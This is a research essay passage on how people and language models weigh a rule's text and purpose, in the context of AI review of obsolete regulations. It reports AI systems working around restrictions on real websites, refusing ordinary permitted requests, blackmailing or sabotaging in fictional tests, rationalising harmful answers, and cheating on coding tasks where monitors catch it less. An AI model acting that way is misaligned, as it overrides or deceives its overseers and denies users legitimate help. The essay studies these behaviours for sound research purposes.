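On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

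A model that works around a restriction may have mistaken it for a technical fault, or may have recognised it and continued anyway. The workaround alone is not enough to tell which. Suspending internet access is a sensible response in either case because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

Stopping to ask would also deal with both. An agent that cannot see the point of a restriction can still infer that somebody may not want the agent to continue, and asking usually causes only a delay. But an agent that stopped at every failing test would be of little use, and people who receive too many questions may stop reading them. Before the market opened on the day of its losses, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them.

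## Experiments on how people and language models judge a rule's purpose

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters choose their cases in advance, so they can count right answers as well as wrong ones. Most of the relevant experiments use short invented stories, and participants usually know what each rule is for.

### A preference for adding

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), which Adams and colleagues published in Nature, reports eight experiments in which people could improve something by taking part of it away. Participants often missed this solution, especially when the instructions didn't mention removal, when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, or when they had more to keep in mind. Adams and colleagues suggest that this habit may be one reason institutions struggle to reduce red tape.

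This addition bias is separate from the weak incentives that Ho and colleagues blamed for the build-up of old laws. An official with a strong incentive to simplify a code might still add a clarification to an obsolete section because they didn't think of deleting it.

Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, looked for the same bias in language models. One task was to turn the letters "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing a single letter. Adding an "a" gives "abba", and removing the first letter gives "bb". Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a letter, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in about 98% of its valid answers. But when the letters were "abab", Llama removed a letter about a third of the time.

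Another task was to make two Lego towers the same height when one had five bricks and the other had four. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a brick in 76% of its valid answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always did, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time.

These results are weaker evidence of a bias than the experiments on people. Santagata and De Nobili counted adding and removing as equally correct, so a model that always added did not miss a better answer. The models are also long out of date, and the Lego results suggest that the preference varies a lot between models.

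In a test closer to legal drafting, *MAC* (2026) had language models write and edit a short list of rules for legal, healthcare or financial tasks. With small models of 3 billion parameters, the one that decided on edits tended to add new rules, and the lists became repetitive. Models with 14 billion parameters had much less trouble. The bias toward adding rules may be weaker still in the largest current models, which are far bigger, but this experiment can't confirm that.

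### How the wording of a request affects deletions

If a city asks a model to "improve" a chapter of its code, the addition bias could lead the model to keep obsolete rules and write new ones around them. A tool like SweetREX evaluates every section for deletion, so it can't miss that option. Its mistakes are more likely to come from its criteria for deletion or from missing information, as with the veterans department's ceiling lifts.

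The instructions therefore probably matter more than any general preference for adding. Neither Adams and colleagues nor Santagata and De Nobili tested a mixture of live and obsolete rules, so their results cannot show whether an AI reviewer would more often delete live rules or keep obsolete ones.

An agency could test how much the wording matters by asking a model both which sections to delete and which to keep. Suppose the model recommends deleting 300 of 1,000 sections, but its list of sections to keep leaves out only 100 of those 300. The other 200 would be kept or deleted depending on the wording of the question. The model's recommendations on them evidently lack firm grounds, so they are the ones for people to check first.

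Results can also depend on how many rules a model reads at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models on whether scenarios broke a given rule. The models found a violation less often when they read the rule in a full set of 57 than when they read it alone. Deciding whether somebody broke a rule is different from deciding whether the rule is useful, but judgments of usefulness might also change when a model reads a whole chapter at a time. A model that reads one section at a time, however, could miss a rule's purpose. In San Francisco, the reason for annual surveillance audits depended on deadlines that were not in the audit rule.

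### Dogs in the restaurant and vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park would also ban bicycles and toy cars. Researchers including Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida have since studied how people answer such questions, and have found that people rely on both a rule's text and its purpose when deciding whether somebody has broken it.

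Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Four rules appeared in their first study, including the one about vehicles and a restaurant's ban on dogs much like Schauer's. The story explained that the restaurant wanted to prevent interruptions by unruly pets, then described four visits:

| Visitor | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
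|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| Colleagues meeting over dinner | No | No |

The researchers compared 115 people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The rule's text and purpose both affected the answers of people and every model. To check that the models weren't repeating published results, the researchers also wrote new stories after the models' training had ended. People unexpectedly relied slightly less on the text in these stories, and so did all four models. In a second study with newer, smaller models, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91.

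A 2026 revision of the paper added a test of newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Extra reasoning made little difference to most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the text when it reasoned longer, but the text still had a large effect.

Time matters more for people. In an earlier experiment whose data Nunes and colleagues reused, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose than people who had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. The purpose was given in the stories they read, whereas an official reviewing an old code may need hours to find it, so the result doesn't mean that a hurried official would be better at protecting useful rules.

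The models' answers also varied less than people's. On a seven-point scale, the typical standard deviation was about 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and 1.2 for people, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' settings to increase variety. Asking one model 240 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 240 people, some of whom might notice something the rest missed.

These experiments are good evidence that language models can use a rule's purpose when they are given it. A model given the reason for ashtrays in aircraft lavatories would probably judge that a smoking ban doesn't make the ashtrays pointless. The experiments can't show whether a model would infer that reason from the regulation alone.

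### When models make exceptions

A model can recognise that a case falls outside a rule's purpose and still refuse to make an exception. Jin and colleagues studied exceptions to everyday rules, such as the rule against jumping a queue, in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022). Language models at the time did little better than chance at predicting when people would allow an exception, according to *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025).

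DiSorbo and colleagues asked 303 people and 13 newer models to make the decisions themselves in ten scenarios, each with six degrees of rule-breaking. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, but the shop charges $10.01. About 92% of people bought the flour, while most models usually refused. People became more flexible as the breach got smaller, whereas the models often treated one cent much like $15.

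Telling models to reason like a consequentialist or a virtue ethicist helped little. GPT-4o, for example, argued on consequentialist grounds against buying the flour because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45 to 41 percentage points.

People's answers are an imperfect standard. In another scenario, 79% of them approved welfare benefits for a family whose income was one dollar over the limit. An official who did so might be breaking the law, and Schauer would say that the limit is only a rule if officials apply it in such cases too. A legislature may want a benefits office to be that strict, even though it is a fault in a shopper to be so strict over a cent.

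Newer models can be just as strict when asked for help getting around a bad rule. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests with the help of an AI model. Most concerned rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that the user had a good reason to break. Across 18 model configurations from families such as GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, the models refused 75.4% of the requests about such rules. They engaged with the objection to the rule in 57.5% of cases but still tended to decline.

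Obsolete rules were one of the 34 kinds of case, so the overall figure may not apply to them. A model could also reasonably refuse to help a baker ignore San Francisco's rule about painted pine boxes and still recommend repealing it. The refusals are therefore better evidence of how an AI agent would act under an obsolete rule than of how it would review one.

Models do much better when someone has written the exception down. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested models on professional rules with documented exceptions. They missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and invoked one that didn't apply in 1.3%. This suggests that simply recording a rule's purpose and known exceptions next to its text could reduce both kinds of error.

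### Training models on reasons

AI companies have begun to do something similar with the rules they give their own models. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI announced *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which dropped much of its detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. The companies hope that a model given the reason for a rule will apply it sensibly in situations the rule's writers didn't foresee.

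In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations. The training worked much better with a second version of the examples, in which the AI system more often explained the ethical reasons for resisting.

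The two sets of examples also differed in another way, however. The researchers produced the best examples by instructing a model to work within established rules, object openly to any rule it found unjust, and leave the final decision to people, so those examples may have taught deference as well as reasoning. Both sets also consisted of demonstrations, so the experiment did not compare a list of rules with the same list plus reasons.

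DiSorbo and colleagues trained models on people's decisions about exceptions, using either yes-or-no answers or full explanations. Explanations worked better for GPT-4o, even though it received only 50 per scenario, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no answers worked slightly better. Both models' decisions also became more like people's in scenarios they had not been trained on.

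Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) make the most direct comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They gave a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, be pro-America, and prefer certain cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had neither preference, which made the effect of training easy to measure. One version of the model learned the rules without reasons. Another learned that the rules bound it because its constitution assigned them, and a third learned to derive the other four rules from American interests.

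All three versions learned the preferences. The researchers then rewarded them for breaking the rule against harm and measured how often they gave harmful answers.

| Study and model | What the researchers measured | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in fictional tests | 15% | About 3% |
| DiSorbo and colleagues, GPT-4o | Average gap from people's refusal rates | 29.3 points | 15.9 points |
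| DiSorbo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average gap from people's refusal rates | 16.2 points | 21.9 points |
| Khursheed and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Harmful answers after training that rewarded them | Little difference | Little difference |

The last result may understate the value of a good reason. The third version learned that it should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason is almost no help in identifying harmful requests, whereas the reason for a lavatory ashtray helps settle new cases. Khursheed and colleagues also ran the initial training only once for each version, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

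Li and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result when they compared bare rules with the same rules plus the values behind them. Explaining the values made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. Together, the experiments suggest that reasons often help, but that the benefit depends on the model and the reasons given.

### Can a model argue its way out of a rule?

Anyone who knows the reason for a rule can argue that the reason doesn't apply today. An AI agent trying to get past a permission check could make that argument, and a firm rule seems harder to get around this way.

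Khursheed and colleagues saw a lot of this kind of arguing after they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The versions that had learned the five rules reached 60% at that point and roughly caught up after 120 steps. By then, 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

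The version that had learned the rules without explanations made excuses about as often as the others, so the explanations were not the cause. A rule against "serious harm" already leaves room to argue about what counts as serious. The experiment doesn't show how often models would make such excuses in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately rewarded them for breaking the rule. But it suggests that removing the explanations from a model's rules would do little to prevent such excuses. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their earlier behaviour.

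Excuses appear in a model's reasoning, so a monitor that reads it could look for arguments that a rule doesn't apply, and developers could then examine the training that produced them. This may not work for every kind of rule-breaking. When the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, monitors in one of the two sets of coding tests caught less of the cheating by models that had learned the rules than by the original model. The models that had learned the rules seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

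A model can also keep reciting a rule it no longer follows. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to send out trading ships. The models first read a large collection of documents about a charter of seven rules for choosing a ship's crew. They then practised on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the practice examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. Yet both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally when asked.

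In another test, the practice examples covered only five of the seven rules. The same model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read the documents, compared with 19% if it hadn't. A second model improved only from 26% to 37%. This is a problem for rules against rare events, because developers cannot demonstrate every such event. Baines and colleagues tested public methods and caution that AI companies may use better ones.

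An agency can't rely on a model's promise to respect safety rules and would learn more from watching what the model deletes in a trial. Limiting what the model can delete is safer where a mistake could be disastrous.

### Supermarkets without a safety pack

Experiments that remove real rules from real workplaces are rare. Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, took part in one between September 2015 and October 2016. Its safety record had stopped improving, and its stores had to work through a monthly "safety pack" of checklists, activities and legal requirements. Oberg (2017), in *The Woolworths Project*, describes how researchers at Griffith University divided 30 stores in and around Brisbane into three groups of ten:

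- The first group kept the existing procedures.
- The second dropped every safety procedure that state or federal law did not require.
- The third dropped the same procedures, and its managers attended three workshops on a different approach to safety.

Stores in the second and third groups could keep any part of the pack they found useful, but 19 of the 20 stopped using it. Staff in these groups rated their managers more highly on leadership, and managers said they spent less time chasing signatures and more time talking to their teams about hazards.

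Oberg reports that injuries causing lost working time fell significantly only in the group with workshops (p = 0.03), and describes the effect as large. Stores that dropped the procedures without workshops had no such fall, so if the fall was real, removing rules was not enough to produce it. The result is encouraging for safety workshops but provides less evidence about deleting rules.

The result is also uncertain. If the researchers ran the same test on each of the three groups, they would have had about a 9% chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck. Oberg argues that extra attention from researchers can't explain the fall in injuries because the research activities were the same everywhere, but only one group attended the workshops. Staff might also have reported fewer of their injuries, although the researchers saw no clear sign of it. The report doesn't say that the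 researchers assigned stores to groups at random, and neighbouring stores often ended up in the same group. Woolworths paid for Oberg's doctoral scholarship.

The trial gives no sign that dropping the safety pack caused a surge in injuries. Ten stores over a year would be too few to detect a small increase, let alone to learn anything about a rare disaster. The stores also kept every procedure required by law, including fire evacuation. SweetREX applies a similar test to government regulations, which Woolworths left in place.

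The trial also left decisions to store staff, who could bring a procedure back if they missed it. In a comment included in the report, one employee complained about an earlier cut that was decided outside the stores. The employee wrote that Woolworths had dropped its preventive maintenance plan to save money, and that equipment now became dangerous before anybody reported it.

### Purposes that the story leaves out

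In the experiments on text and purpose, the researchers told the models why each rule existed. In the experiments on exceptions, the reason was usually easy to guess. Most people know, for example, why a friend might set a limit on the price of flour. STARA's accuracy tests did not cover purpose. None of these studies tested whether a model can find the rules in a real legal code that still protect somebody for a reason missing from the text and the files.

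Such a test would need a mix of rules whose hidden purpose later came to light and rules that people had confirmed to be obsolete. Well-known cases, such as aircraft ashtrays, would not work because current models have probably read about them. Researchers could adapt the precaution that Nunes and colleagues took by using only discoveries made after a model's training ended. These could come from public comments on proposed repeals, or from San Francisco's consultation with its departments if the city released the answers.

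For each rule, the model would receive only the text and records available before the discovery and would estimate the chance that the rule still had a purpose. It might give a higher estimate for a rule that concerned fire in a confined space, or one that several countries had adopted independently, than for a rule about newspaper racks. If its estimates were no higher for the useful rules than for the obsolete ones, an agency would have to learn which rules were still useful from the people who live and work under them.
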